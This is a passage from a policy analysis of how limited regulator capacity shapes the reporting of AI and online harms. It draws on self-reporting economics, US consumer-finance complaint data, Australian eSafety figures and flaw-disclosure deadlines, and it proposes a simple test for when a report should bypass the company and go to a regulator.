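No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI companies strengthened their safeguards when enforcement grew, or weakened them when it shrank. The nearest case is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use such tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

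In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. An employer that inferred from those figures that its chance of being caught was about one in 17 would have a financial reason to comply only if the fine were more than 17 times what it gained by breaking the law.

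The audit found weak enforcement and apparent violations, but it did not show that one caused the other. Some employers may never have heard of the law, and nobody measured whether compliance fell as others learned how little the city was checking. In response to the audit, the law firm DLA Piper encouraged employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Becker's rule would predict that advice, but it is weak evidence of what the firm's clients did.

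The Grok case is no clearer. X promised changes within days of Ofcom opening its investigation, yet sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website months later. Ofcom's threat may have weakened as time passed without a penalty. But X also faced national bans and bad publicity, and users had learned to get around the restrictions, so it is unclear how much of X's response was due to Ofcom.

The FTC's warning letters to 12 nudify companies may provide a better test. Anyone could check which of the 12 have since added a way to request removal, and compare the group with similar companies that got no letter. The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models is harder to study because it began applying to all of them on the same day in August.

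## How overload changes what companies and users report

A shortage of staff at any tier can affect whether a company reports a harm it learns of. The decision also depends on whom the report exposes. A developer that reports a fault in its own model may be fined, so staying silent is more attractive when the regulator is weak. Reporting a dangerous user exposes someone else and protects the developer from blame, so the developer may report far too many people, even if the police have no time to investigate them.

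### What a company gains when a tier is short of staff

A company chooses how many people review the reports it receives. With ten reviewers and 100 reports a day, each report gets 48 minutes. With two reviewers, each gets less than ten minutes, which is enough to read a screenshot and send a standard reply but rarely enough to find the logs and test the model. The company saves eight salaries and finds fewer faults, so it has fewer to report, because reporting deadlines usually start at discovery. Outsiders are unlikely to notice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so nobody knows how many near misses a careful developer should find.

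If the regulator is short of staff, a developer risks little by reporting late or vaguely. It might write that "some users received inaccurate health information" and leave out the model version, the number of users and the doses. A regulator with a year's backlog may not ask for those details until the developer has replaced the model. In many countries, regulators lack powers as well as staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings.

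Overloaded police give a company a different advantage. Once it has made a referral, it can say that it warned the police, who must do the remaining work and take the blame if they get it wrong. Careless referrals are also less likely to hurt the company. If officers visit only one in ten of the people it reports, most of its mistakes will never frighten a customer or attract bad press.

### When a firm will report itself

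Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when an offender has a financial reason to confess. Suppose the authority has a chance *p* of discovering a violation and fines the offender *s* if it does. An offender that reports itself pays a smaller fine, *r*, for certain. An offender that cares only about money will report when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, the fine it can expect on average if it stays silent.

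With a fine of €10 million, the chance of discovery makes a large difference:

- At a 30% chance, silence costs €3 million on average, so the firm reports itself if the discount is at least 70%.
- At a 10% chance, silence costs €1 million on average, so the discount must be at least 90%.

A regulator that loses investigators must therefore offer more leniency to keep receiving the same reports. This restores reporting but not deterrence. If breaking the rule is worth €2 million, the firm in this example complies when the chance of discovery is 30%. If the chance falls to 10% and the regulator offers a 90% discount on the fine, the firm breaks the rule, reports itself, pays €1 million and keeps the other €1 million.

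Self-reports can also add to a weak regulator's workload. They save the effort of investigating firms that confess, but staff must process every confession, including those from firms they would never have investigated. Kaplow and Shavell put the saving per offender at *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability of investigation, *c* the effort of an investigation and *d* the effort of processing a case. If an investigation takes 100 hours and processing takes ten, each self-report saves 23 hours when the regulator would have investigated 30% of firms. If it would have investigated only 5%, each self-report adds four and a half hours of work. The report may still be worth having, because people can limit the damage from a toxic spill or a faulty model if they hear about it early.

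Kaplow and Shavell give three likely reasons why many offenders stay silent. The discount may be too small, and they thought it often was. Some offenders underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule, while others know they are unlikely to be caught. A developer with two reviewers could easily be unaware that it has broken a rule.

The AI laws described earlier rely mainly on penalties for silence, but the same comparison applies, with *r* as the company's total cost of reporting. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so a developer that sees a 10% chance of discovery gains by reporting only if a report costs it less than $100,000. Legal fees and bad publicity could easily exceed that. Reporting becomes more attractive if the developer expects discovery to also bring lawsuits and worse publicity.

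However, a backlog can also encourage companies to report, because a report that the regulator may never read carries less risk. The company's best choice may then be to report on time but say very little, which avoids a penalty for silence and is unlikely to prompt an investigation. If the regulator measured compliance by counting reports, compliance would look good even though the reports contained little information.

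The penalty reduction for self-reporting should also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one to someone who waits until the police have a lot. An AI regulator could likewise treat a developer more leniently if it reports a fault before anyone else has noticed it than if it reports the fault after a journalist asks about it.

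### Why banks cried wolf

Defensive reporting means reporting far more than is useful in order to avoid blame for missing something. The standard economic account comes from banking. American banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and investigators use the reports to decide where to look for money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), Takáts shows how these reports can become useless when fines are high.

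In his model, the bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent, and it cannot fit everything it knows into a short report. The government fines it for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report.

Suppose a report costs a bank $500, and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks fail to report. If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with at least a 1% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $10 million, it reports any with at least a 0.1% chance. The extra reports concern less suspicious transactions, and investigators cannot tell them from the rest. At the extreme, the bank reports every transaction, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported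 none. As the fine rises, prosecutions therefore increase at first, then fall back to the level they would reach without any reports.

American data fit this pattern. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005, the agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything, to keep regulators and prosecutors away. One bank had reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

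These are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons. Later evidence from Italy is also more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks reported more after they were inspected. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so closer supervision doesn't necessarily produce large numbers of useless ones.

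Takáts recommends lower fines, and perhaps a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record. He would also charge banks a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others less informative. In the example, a fee of $4,500 would raise the cost of a report to $5,000 and bring the threshold back to 1%, even with the $10 million fine. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. He also argues that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more. A bank that misses a case is then more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine is enough to keep it alert.

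AI companies that refer users to the police face a similar imbalance. A company that fails to report a future killer may face lawsuits from every victim's family, while a mistaken referral usually has few consequences for the company. This gives companies a reason to lower their thresholds for reporting, though it does not show that any has set them too low. OpenAI widened its criteria and still made only about 200 referrals in three months.

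Charging companies a fee to warn the police about a possible killing would be hard to defend, and might deter an important report. But unlike the banks in the model, AI companies can send the evidence. If the police required it with each referral, the time needed to prepare it would discourage careless reports much as a fee would.

### A complaint system that lost much of its enforcer

American consumer finance offers a test of what happens when companies answer complaints first and the regulator above them shrinks. When a customer complains to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bureau forwards the complaint to the company, usually within a day. The company has 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It can offer money, another remedy such as correcting a credit report, or only an explanation. The bureau uses complaints to look for wider problems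 and decide which companies to pursue, so a company's incentive to help the customer depends partly on whether the bureau might pursue it.

That threat weakened sharply in 2025. In February a new acting director ordered the CFPB to stop nearly all its work. Under him it froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including one against the credit bureau TransUnion, according to ProPublica's *Credit Bureaus Are Leaving More Mistakes on Frustrated Consumers’ Reports*. The CFPB had 1,758 staff in September 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues 2024 Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026). By May 2026 it had fewer than 1,200, and Congress had cut its funding cap by nearly half, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

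The table compares the year before the cuts with the year they began. The figures come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2025) and the following year's report (2026), except for the 2024 total of money paid, which comes from WTOP.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaints received** | 3,187,900 | 6,635,400 |
| **Complaints sent to companies** | 2,829,400 | 5,984,100 |
| **Timely replies** | 99.7% | 99.6% |
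| **Customer got money** | 0.8% | Under 1% |
| **Customer got another remedy** | 48% | 37% |
| **Customer got only an explanation** | 46% | 53% |
| **Total money paid** | $93.5m | $104.8m |
| **Money per complaint received** | $29 | $16 |

The CFPB took an average of six days to forward complaints during the disruption, up from less than a day, but had recovered by mid-March, according to Ivey (2025), in *CFPB Complaint Processing Back on Track*. Companies' response times barely changed. The main exception was student loans, where the share of complaints that got no timely answer rose from 6% to 31%.

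However, customers were less likely to get a remedy. ProPublica found that Experian, another large credit bureau, gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for years, but it dropped sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. In the WTOP article, which U.S. News originally published, former CFPB employees suggest that companies may be betting the CFPB will no longer pursue them. The earlier history fits that view. ProPublica reports that the relief rate for credit reporting complaints had risen to about ten times its 2020 level under the previous administration, when the CFPB had strong political support.

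The data do not show why the success rate fell, because the complaints changed too. Companies provided a non-monetary remedy for about 1.4 million complaints in 2024 and 2.2 million in 2025, so more complaints succeeded even as the rate fell. If many of the extra complaints had no merit, the rate would have fallen even under a strong regulator. The share of money-transfer complaints that ended in a payment dropped from 8% to 2%, but American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes a surge in complaints about payment scams. Complaints about domestic transfers rose from roughly 1,300 to 29,000 in the first half of the year, and companies may have refused scam victims more often than other customers.

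Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the customer of fraud, and a single national credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. That bureau may have received most of the fraudulent complaints, or it may have found that it could call complaints fraudulent without anyone checking. Auditors could find out which by contacting the people named in a random sample of the returned complaints.

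A regulator that relies on AI developers to answer complaints first should measure more than how quickly they reply, because a developer can answer every report of a wrong drug dose within 15 days without fixing the fault in the model.

### Why victims stop reporting

Reporting takes effort, so people are less likely to do it when they expect nothing to happen. Suppose a request to remove a fake image takes 20 minutes. The victim spends an average of 40 minutes per image removed if half of requests succeed, but more than three hours if one in ten does, and someone may post new copies in the meantime. When she gives up, the platform's complaint figures improve. Cebrian and colleagues included this kind of discouragement in their simulated regulator, but they assumed the effect rather than measuring it.

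Complaints to the CFPB more than doubled in the year the bureau was cut back, and in May 2026 they were on course for another record, so the figures do not show simple fatigue. Many customers had been disappointed even before the cuts. PYMNTS's *CFPB Ombudsman’s Office Fields Record Number of Inquiries in FY2024* describes people who found the company's reply unsatisfactory and had expected the bureau to do more. But a rising total can hide fatigue. If 100,000 discouraged customers stopped complaining while other people and their software sent three million more complaints, nobody would see the loss in the annual figure. To detect it, researchers would have to track whether people whose complaints failed complain again less often than people whose complaints succeeded.

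Visible enforcement seems to encourage reports. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), complaints from members of the armed forces jumped after the CFPB took action against Navy Federal, a credit union that serves them. The CFPB later dropped its order, and the federation says these customers then became less likely to get relief, while their complaints stayed within recent norms. CFPB totals show complaints from military families rising from 97,900 in 2024 to 136,300 in 2025, so this group offers no clear evidence of reporting fatigue.

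A regulator can also discourage reports deliberately. In February 2026 the CFPB added a notice in capital letters warning people not to complain until they had taken several other steps. The agency now tells people with an error on their credit report to dispute it with the credit bureau first, which it says the law requires. Consumer groups expect the notice to deter people from complaining. Someone who has already spent months arguing with a company may read the notice as an instruction to start again.

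### Complaints written by software

In its 2026 report, the CFPB says large language models and AI agents have helped "bad actors" flood its system with duplicate and spurious complaints, making it harder to deal with genuine grievances and to use complaints to find risky companies. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025. The bureau particularly blames credit repair operators, who offer to remove damaging entries from people's credit reports and can send the same dispute many times.

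The increase in complaints is well documented, but the bureau published no count of how many AI wrote. The total had already risen from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Complaints that companies sent back without a substantive answer, for reasons such as suspected fraud or an unauthorised sender, rose by about 456,000 between 2024 and 2025, only 13% of the increase in all complaints. Companies may have missed many spurious complaints, but they also had a reason to reject genuine ones. The bureau's leaders want fewer complaints, which is another reason for some caution about their explanation.

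Whatever the cause, the volume leaves people too little time to investigate each complaint, although software can still forward them. A proposal from March 2026 would leave 81 people on the team that handles complaints. At the 2025 volume, each would be responsible for about 82,000 complaints a year, or one every 90 seconds of the working day.

AI regulators could face the same problem with less warning. One person with an agent could file 10,000 reports about a rival's chatbot overnight, each worded differently so that software cannot easily detect the duplicates. Rejecting every report that sounds chatbot-written would be a mistake, because many people with real complaints use chatbots to write them. Requiring more paperwork would not help much either, since an agent can fill in forms faster than a victim can.

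The CFPB's plan to authenticate senders is more promising. An identity check is a small nuisance for a person with one complaint, but someone sending 10,000 under false names would have to pass 10,000 checks. But checks would also deter employees and victims who are afraid to give their names, so a regulator would need a separate channel for them.

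## Which harms should skip tiers

If a victim has to complain to the company before a regulator will look at her case, she loses time when the company does nothing. But if everyone went straight to the regulator, its staff would spend many hours on problems that companies would have fixed anyway. Deciding which harms should skip tiers means weighing the delay to victims against the regulator's staff time.

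### A test with five numbers

Suppose a report could go to a platform first or straight to a regulator. Five numbers matter:

- *q* is the chance that the case will need the regulator anyway.
- *h* is the harm done by each day of delay.
- *d* is the number of days lost if the report goes to the platform first.
- *s* is the number of hours the regulator needs to handle the case.
- *v* is the value of an hour of the regulator's time, measured by the harm that hour would avert on another case.

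If the case does need the regulator, starting with the platform causes *h* × *d* of avoidable harm. Skipping the platform takes no extra staff time, because the regulator would have spent the *s* hours sooner or later. If the platform would have solved the problem, skipping wastes those hours, at a cost of *v* × *s*. Nobody knows in advance which case it is, so each cost counts in proportion to its chance. The report should skip the platform when

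*q* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *v* × *s*

Suppose a report has a 30% chance of needing the regulator, the harm is ten units a day, and the platform would take a week to handle it. The regulator would need four hours, each worth five units. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 × 7 = 21 units from waiting and 0.7 × 5 × 4 = 14 units from skipping the platform, so the report should go straight to the regulator.

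With the other numbers fixed, the answer changes when *q* falls below *vs* ÷ (*vs* + *hd*), which here is 20 ÷ 90, or 22%. A regulator therefore needs to know only whether platforms leave more or less than about a fifth of such cases unsolved, not the precise value of *q*.

This model is new, and nobody has tested it on real cases. It also assumes that the platform and the regulator would solve a problem equally well, and that the regulator can tell how much harm each day of delay causes.

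### Scarcity raises the bar

If a budget cut or a surge in reports doubles the value of the regulator's time, the loss from skipping rises from 14 units to 28. The loss from waiting is still 21, so the same report should now go to the platform first. The break-even value of *q* rises from 22% to 36%. The victim suffers as much as before, but the regulator's time is now worth more to people with other cases.

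This result is uncomfortable because platforms have less reason to deal with complaints when the regulator is overloaded, which is when victims may most need a way around them. But if that neglect raises *q* from 30% to 40%, waiting leads to a loss of 28 units and skipping to a loss of 24, so the report should skip after all.

An understaffed regulator should therefore check how platforms are treating complaints before it sends more people back to them. The US consumer finance bureau told people to try other steps first while companies were granting remedies less often. If those companies had become less willing to help, *q* had risen, and the bureau may have tightened its rule at the wrong time.

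A regulator's backlog can also remove most of the benefit of skipping a tier. Suppose a fake image does ten units of harm a day in its first week and one unit a day after that. If the regulator starts work at once, skipping a week at the platform prevents 70 units of harm. If the regulator takes 30 days to open any report, skipping that week prevents only seven units, because the most harmful week is over before the regulator opens the report by either route. A fast route for urgent harms therefore needs staff who read its reports the same day.

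### What the formula leaves out

The formula poorly describes irreversible harm because it treats harm as building up steadily and as something that can be traded against staff time. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four steps: whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore it technically and repair the effects on society. A developer whose model weights have been stolen may pass the second step because it still controls its own servers, but fail the first because it cannot recall the copies.

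A report should skip tiers whenever there is credible evidence of irreversible harm and the higher tier still has time to prevent it. Without the second condition, the rule would rush through cases where the damage is already complete. This rule is simpler than keeping the formula and putting a very large number on a death. A 1% daily chance of a death valued at 10,000 units gives an *h* of 100, which in the example makes the loss from waiting 15 times the loss from skipping. But enough minor complaints could still outweigh the death, a result many people would reject.

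The formula also treats *q* as known, but the data used to estimate it usually come from the first tier. A company that closes every report without fixing anything will seem to need the regulator very rarely. Regulators can estimate *q* better by asking a sample of reporters whether the harm stopped.

Some companies are plainly unfit to handle reports first. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator published findings on four AI companion services. Three of them, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in what users typed (eSafety, 2026). Chub AI and Nomi also failed to check all their relevant models for unlawful or harmful material. A company that ignores signs of self-harm in users' messages is unlikely to handle complaints well. A report should skip the first tier if the company there caused the harm or makes money from it,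 as nudify apps do, unless the company has a good record of fixing such problems.

Skipping a tier helps only if the higher tier has the power that the first tier refuses to use. A woman whom Grok had undressed in a fake image could have gone to eSafety, which can seek the removal of specific images of adults. But eSafety (2026) explained that its codes on unlawful material covered only child sexual exploitation, so it could not use them against systemic abuse of adults' images. Australia has since closed part of this gap. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. A general-purpose chatbot such as Grok probably doesn't fit that description.

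The September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), directs these notices to app stores and search engines, which have 24 hours to comply. The regulator can therefore cut off a nudify app without its owner's help.

Reporting to the first tier can also alert a suspect. When a platform closes an account, the user may delete evidence or return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. If the police may want to investigate, the company should save the evidence and ask them before closing the account, unless the delay would put someone in danger. Employees who report their own employer face a similar problem, because the people they tell first may be responsible for the harm.

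### Sending a report to two tiers at once

A reporter can often use both tiers at once. In the example, the victim could send her report to the platform and the regulator together. The regulator would spend 15 minutes recording it and checking back a day later, and would open a case only if the platform had not solved the problem by then. The table shows the average loss from each route, in units of harm.

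| Route | An hour is worth 5 | An hour is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform first** | 21 | 21 |
| **Straight to the regulator** | 14 | 28 |
| **Both, with a one-day deadline** | 4.25 to 11.25 | 5.5 to 19.5 |

The lower figures assume that the platform solves within a day every case it would eventually solve. The higher figures assume that it solves only half of them in that time, so the regulator takes up the other half unnecessarily. Even the higher figures for using both routes are below those for either route alone, and using both remains the best choice when staff time becomes scarcer. Most of the gain comes from the deadline, which cuts the delay from seven days to one.

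In the second half of 2025, eSafety received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to share an intimate image. It says that victims often report to the online service as well, which may remove material before eSafety has assessed the complaint. Some of these cases need several tiers because no single one can solve them. If the blackmailer has not posted the image yet, there is nothing to take down, but the service can still close his account and the police can look for him.

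When two tiers are used, staff in each may assume the other is handling the case, and work may be done twice. A shared case number and a named lead would prevent much of this. Reports that might tip off a suspect should go only to the police until the police agree to involve the company.

### Always-notify lists and fast routes

Staff can't run a calculation for every urgent report, so some systems have rules set in advance for which reports skip the lower tiers. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations include a short list of diseases that countries must report to the organization even if there is only one case. Gomez and colleagues give smallpox, SARS and new types of influenza that spread among people as examples.

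In the test, smallpox has a huge *h* and a *q* close to 1, because no local clinic could handle an outbreak alone. The result would always be the same, so calculating it would only waste time. Gomez and colleagues used this list as the model for the AI incidents they would escalate at once, such as the theft of model weights.

Such a list has to stay short. Suppose a regulator adds a category that brings in 100 reports a year, only five of which need the regulator's help. With the values from the first example, skipping tiers prevents 350 units of harm in those five cases. The other 95 reports take up 380 hours, which could otherwise have prevented 1,900 units. A category belongs on the list only if nearly every report in it would pass the test.

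California's SB 53 requires developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which can be the police. Ordinary reports have a longer deadline and go to the state's emergency services office.

This route is open only to events that meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A user's plan for a shooting, as in sample report (c), would not normally qualify, even if the attack were imminent.

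### What happens on Australia's routes

Australia requires complaints about child cyberbullying and serious online abuse of adults to go to the platform first, but not complaints about image-based abuse, so the two routes can be compared. Until recently, the platform-first rule gave platforms 48 hours to act. eSafety (2025) encouraged victims of image-based abuse to report it, including when the images were deepfakes.

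Figures that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law show what happened on each route in the year to June 2025. The percentages are shares of valid complaints.

| | Child cyberbullying | Adult cyber abuse | Image-based abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the platform go first?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Complaints received** | 3,406 | 3,642 | 6,279 |
| **Valid complaints** | 3,173 | 3,407 | 5,655 |
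| **Met the legal threshold** | 1,389 (44%) | 123 (4%) | 4,636 (82%) |
| **Informal notifications to platforms** | 806 | 219 | 775 |
| **Formal removal notices** | 2 | 6 | 1 |

A separate scheme for illegal and restricted content also doesn't require people to complain to the platform first. It received 19,800 complaints and led to eight removal notices. Child abuse material made up 85% of the reported items.

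The share of complaints that met the legal threshold is a rough stand-in for *q*. It is probably too high, since a platform might have removed some of that material without eSafety's help. Still, it allows a trial of the test. Keep a daily harm of ten, four hours of work and a value of five per hour, and set the delay at two days to match the 48-hour rule:

- For image-based abuse, waiting costs 16.4 units and skipping costs 3.6, so victims should skip.
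- For child cyberbullying, waiting costs 8.8 and skipping costs 11.2, so the platform should go first.
- For adult cyber abuse, waiting costs 0.7 and skipping costs 19.3, so the platform should clearly go first.

These answers match Australia's rules, but three of the inputs are invented, and the harm per day surely differs between the schemes. The result for cyberbullying is also close. If platforms could take a week instead of two days, waiting would cause about 31 units of harm, and a bullied child should go straight to eSafety. Requiring people to complain to a platform first is much easier to defend when the platform has a short deadline.

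It is harder to tell why formal notices are rare. eSafety issued nine across the three schemes in the table, for more than 12,000 valid complaints. It relies much more on informal notifications, which tell a platform about harmful material but do not direct it to act, as eSafety explains in *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act* (2026). Platforms may usually remove material once a regulator points it out, which is how the enforcement pyramid should work, or eSafety may have lacked the staff or legal grounds to order more removals. We can't tell which from these figures because they do not show how often platforms complied.

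The figures also provide little information about AI. Of the image-based complaints that year, eSafety (2025) classed only 52 as digitally altered intimate images, compared with 2,852 as sexual extortion with a threat to share. Staff may have filed some AI images under other categories, such as "posted online".

Australia has now loosened its platform-first rule. The September draft cut the wait from 48 hours to 24 and let eSafety waive the complaint to the platform if the platform has no working or accessible way to complain, or if complaining would create a foreseeable risk of further harm. The second exception could cover a victim whose abuser would find out about the complaint. eSafety could also act without a new complaint if someone reposted material within six months of a removal notice, even if it had been cropped or turned into a screenshot.

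Each of these exceptions covers cases where reporting to the platform first would achieve little or make things worse. But victims have to apply for a waiver and eSafety has to assess each application, so a waiver will save little time if applications join the main queue.

Parliament amended the bill before passing it on 25 November 2026, so the final wording may differ. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the Act covers AI chatbots and raises the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. If the threat of that penalty makes platforms handle complaints properly, *q* will fall and fewer people will need to skip the platforms.

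### Dialogue, exaggeration and unfamiliar harms

John Braithwaite would probably object to any list of harms that skip tiers. He presumes that even grave matters should start with dialogue. In his pyramid, the regulator should respond to how the firm behaves rather than specify in advance which types of matter belong at which level. He cites a study by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson of business students' intentions to commit corporate crimes. Among students with personal moral codes, those codes predicted compliance better than the students' calculations about punishment did. If many managers are like these students, a polite complaint to the company will often work.

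Braithwaite's argument is about sanctions, though, and a regulator that receives a report directly can still start with a friendly phone call to the platform. The regulator can also use the test to take a platform's conduct into account, because *q* can differ between companies. If one platform solves 90% of cyberbullying complaints and another solves 40%, the regulator can send victims back to the first and accept reports about the second directly. A platform that improves would regain the chance to handle complaints first, much as a reformed firm moves down Braithwaite's pyramid.

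A more practical worry is that people will exaggerate to get into the fast queue. If exaggerated claims halved *q* in the first example to 15%, waiting would cause a loss of 10.5 units and skipping a loss of 17, so the regulator would have to close the fast queue to everyone, including honest victims.

eSafety's image-based scheme shows little sign of fabrication, since staff recorded only three complaints that year as hoaxes. But they would not have counted a real but minor problem described as an emergency as a hoax. The low success rate for adult cyber abuse complaints isn't good evidence of exaggeration either. More than a third of those complaints concerned defamation, and people who feel defamed may sincerely believe that a safety regulator can help.

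The best protection against exaggerated reports is to base the fast route on facts that staff can check quickly. If people rate the seriousness of their own reports, everyone has a reason to choose the top score. Staff can much more quickly verify whether an image shows a child, whether it is still online and whether a message names a time and place. If half of 100 urgent reports are exaggerated, checking them all for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours and avoids 200 hours of unnecessary casework. Staff should return exaggerated reports to the normal queue without penalizing the people who made them, because a frightened victim may sincerely overstate the danger.

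Lists also miss harms that nobody thought of when writing them, so the health regulations have a second route for unlisted events, which included COVID-19 in 2019. A country must notify the World Health Organization of an unlisted event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

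AI regulators could combine a short list with a general test in the same way. The general test will work badly at first for harms that nobody knows how to measure, such as manipulation and psychological damage. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend defining these harms provisionally, even if imperfectly, and choosing measurable proxies before an incident occurs. For a companion chatbot, a proxy might be the number of users who say they have stopped seeing friends. Staff under time pressure could apply this more easily than they could judge whether the product causes "serious psychological harm".

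### The test applied to the five sample reports

The table applies the test to the five reports introduced at the start, assuming an hour of the higher tier's time is always worth five units. The inputs are guesses, so the last column shows how wrong a guess would have to be to change the result.

| Report | *q*, *h*, *d*, *s* | Cost of waiting | Cost of skipping | Answer | What would change it |
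|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) Wrong drug dose, nobody hurt** | 5%, 4, 7, 10 | 1.4 | 47.5 | Leave it with the developer | The developer fails to fix more than 64% of such faults |
| **(b) Fake sexual image of a schoolgirl** | 50%, 50, 2, 4 | 50 | 10 | Tell the regulator and the platform together | The platform removes more than five in six such images without help |
| **(c) Plan for an attack** | 40%, 1,000, 1, 20 | 400 | 60 | Tell the police at once | Fewer than one in 11 such referrals is right |
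| **(d) Agent inside an outside organisation's system** | 80%, 40, 10, 40 | 320 | 40 | Tell the regulator and the organisation at once | The developer and the organisation close the hole within a day |
| **(e) Mild dependence on a companion chatbot** | 5%, 0.1, 30, 1 | 0.15 | 4.75 | Leave it with the developer, but count it | The regulator treats 2,000 such complaints as one case |

Whether (c) should skip tiers depends on human review. In the earlier example of police referrals, more than one in 11 referrals were right under both strict and looser review. Without review, the share fell far below that, so an automated flag should not go to the police on its own. But the rule can't require certainty either. A reviewer who thinks a plan has a one in five chance of being real should refer it.

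For (e), pooling the complaints changes the result even if the developer is just as likely to fix the problem. If 2,000 people each suffer 0.1 units of harm a day, the total is 200 units a day. If one investigation takes 40 hours, the average loss is 300 units from waiting a month and 190 from skipping straight to the regulator. So the regulator should open a single case about the product and leave the individual complaints with the developer. A user who mentions suicide needs crisis support immediately and should not be part of this calculation.

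Scarcity affects these five reports less than it affects the first example. Doubling the value of staff time would not change any of the answers, and (b) should wait for the platform only if an hour were worth more than five times its original value. An overloaded regulator can therefore keep its fast route open for the clearest cases and ask more people with borderline cases to start with the company.

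## Ways to get more from limited enforcement capacity

Sending borderline cases back to the company saves a regulator time only if the company then deals with them. In other fields, regulators have shifted some of their work to companies, charities, lawyers and software, with mixed results.

### Deadlines that move a report up

Under an automatic deadline, a report goes to the next tier if the company has not dealt with it within a set time. Nobody has to judge whether the company has had long enough, and the victim doesn't have to start again.

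Computer security has long used deadlines of this kind. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the makers, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Neither can fine anyone, so their only threat is to publish. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* describes a similar approach among British watchdogs in the 1990s, such as the prisons inspectorate. They had no formal power to punish the public bodies they oversaw, so they moved from advice to warnings and then got the media to shame bodies that ignored them.

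Publicly disclosing a flaw seems to speed up its repair. Ashish Arora and three co-authors estimated in 2010 that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, though other changes in those years may have contributed.

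AI developers face less of this pressure. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of a public trial in which people reported flaws in the language model OLMo, notes that AI has no comparable culture of disclosure. Many researchers also risk being banned for looking for flaws. Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection in an open letter in March 2024.

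In 2025, Shayne Longpre and a group of security, legal and AI specialists proposed standard flaw reports, protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a system for sending each report to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and built a tool to connect them. The systems requested between seven and 53 pieces of information, and only three let reporters stay anonymous. The new tool requires six answers and can send one report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but it does not require any of them to reply by a set date.

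Nobody yet knows how the tool will affect reporting rates, triage or coordination between organisations, and Longpre and colleagues leave these questions for later research. The tool could also add to the backlog. If a reporter sends one flaw to 20 organisations and each spends 15 minutes on it, that report takes five hours of staff time in total.

The deadline for a harm report has to match how quickly the harm occurs. A software flaw may hurt nobody for 45 days, but a fake image of a schoolgirl does most of its damage in the first few days. *To Err is AI* also warns that publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and publicity would hurt the girl further. Her report should stay private and move to a regulator after about a day.

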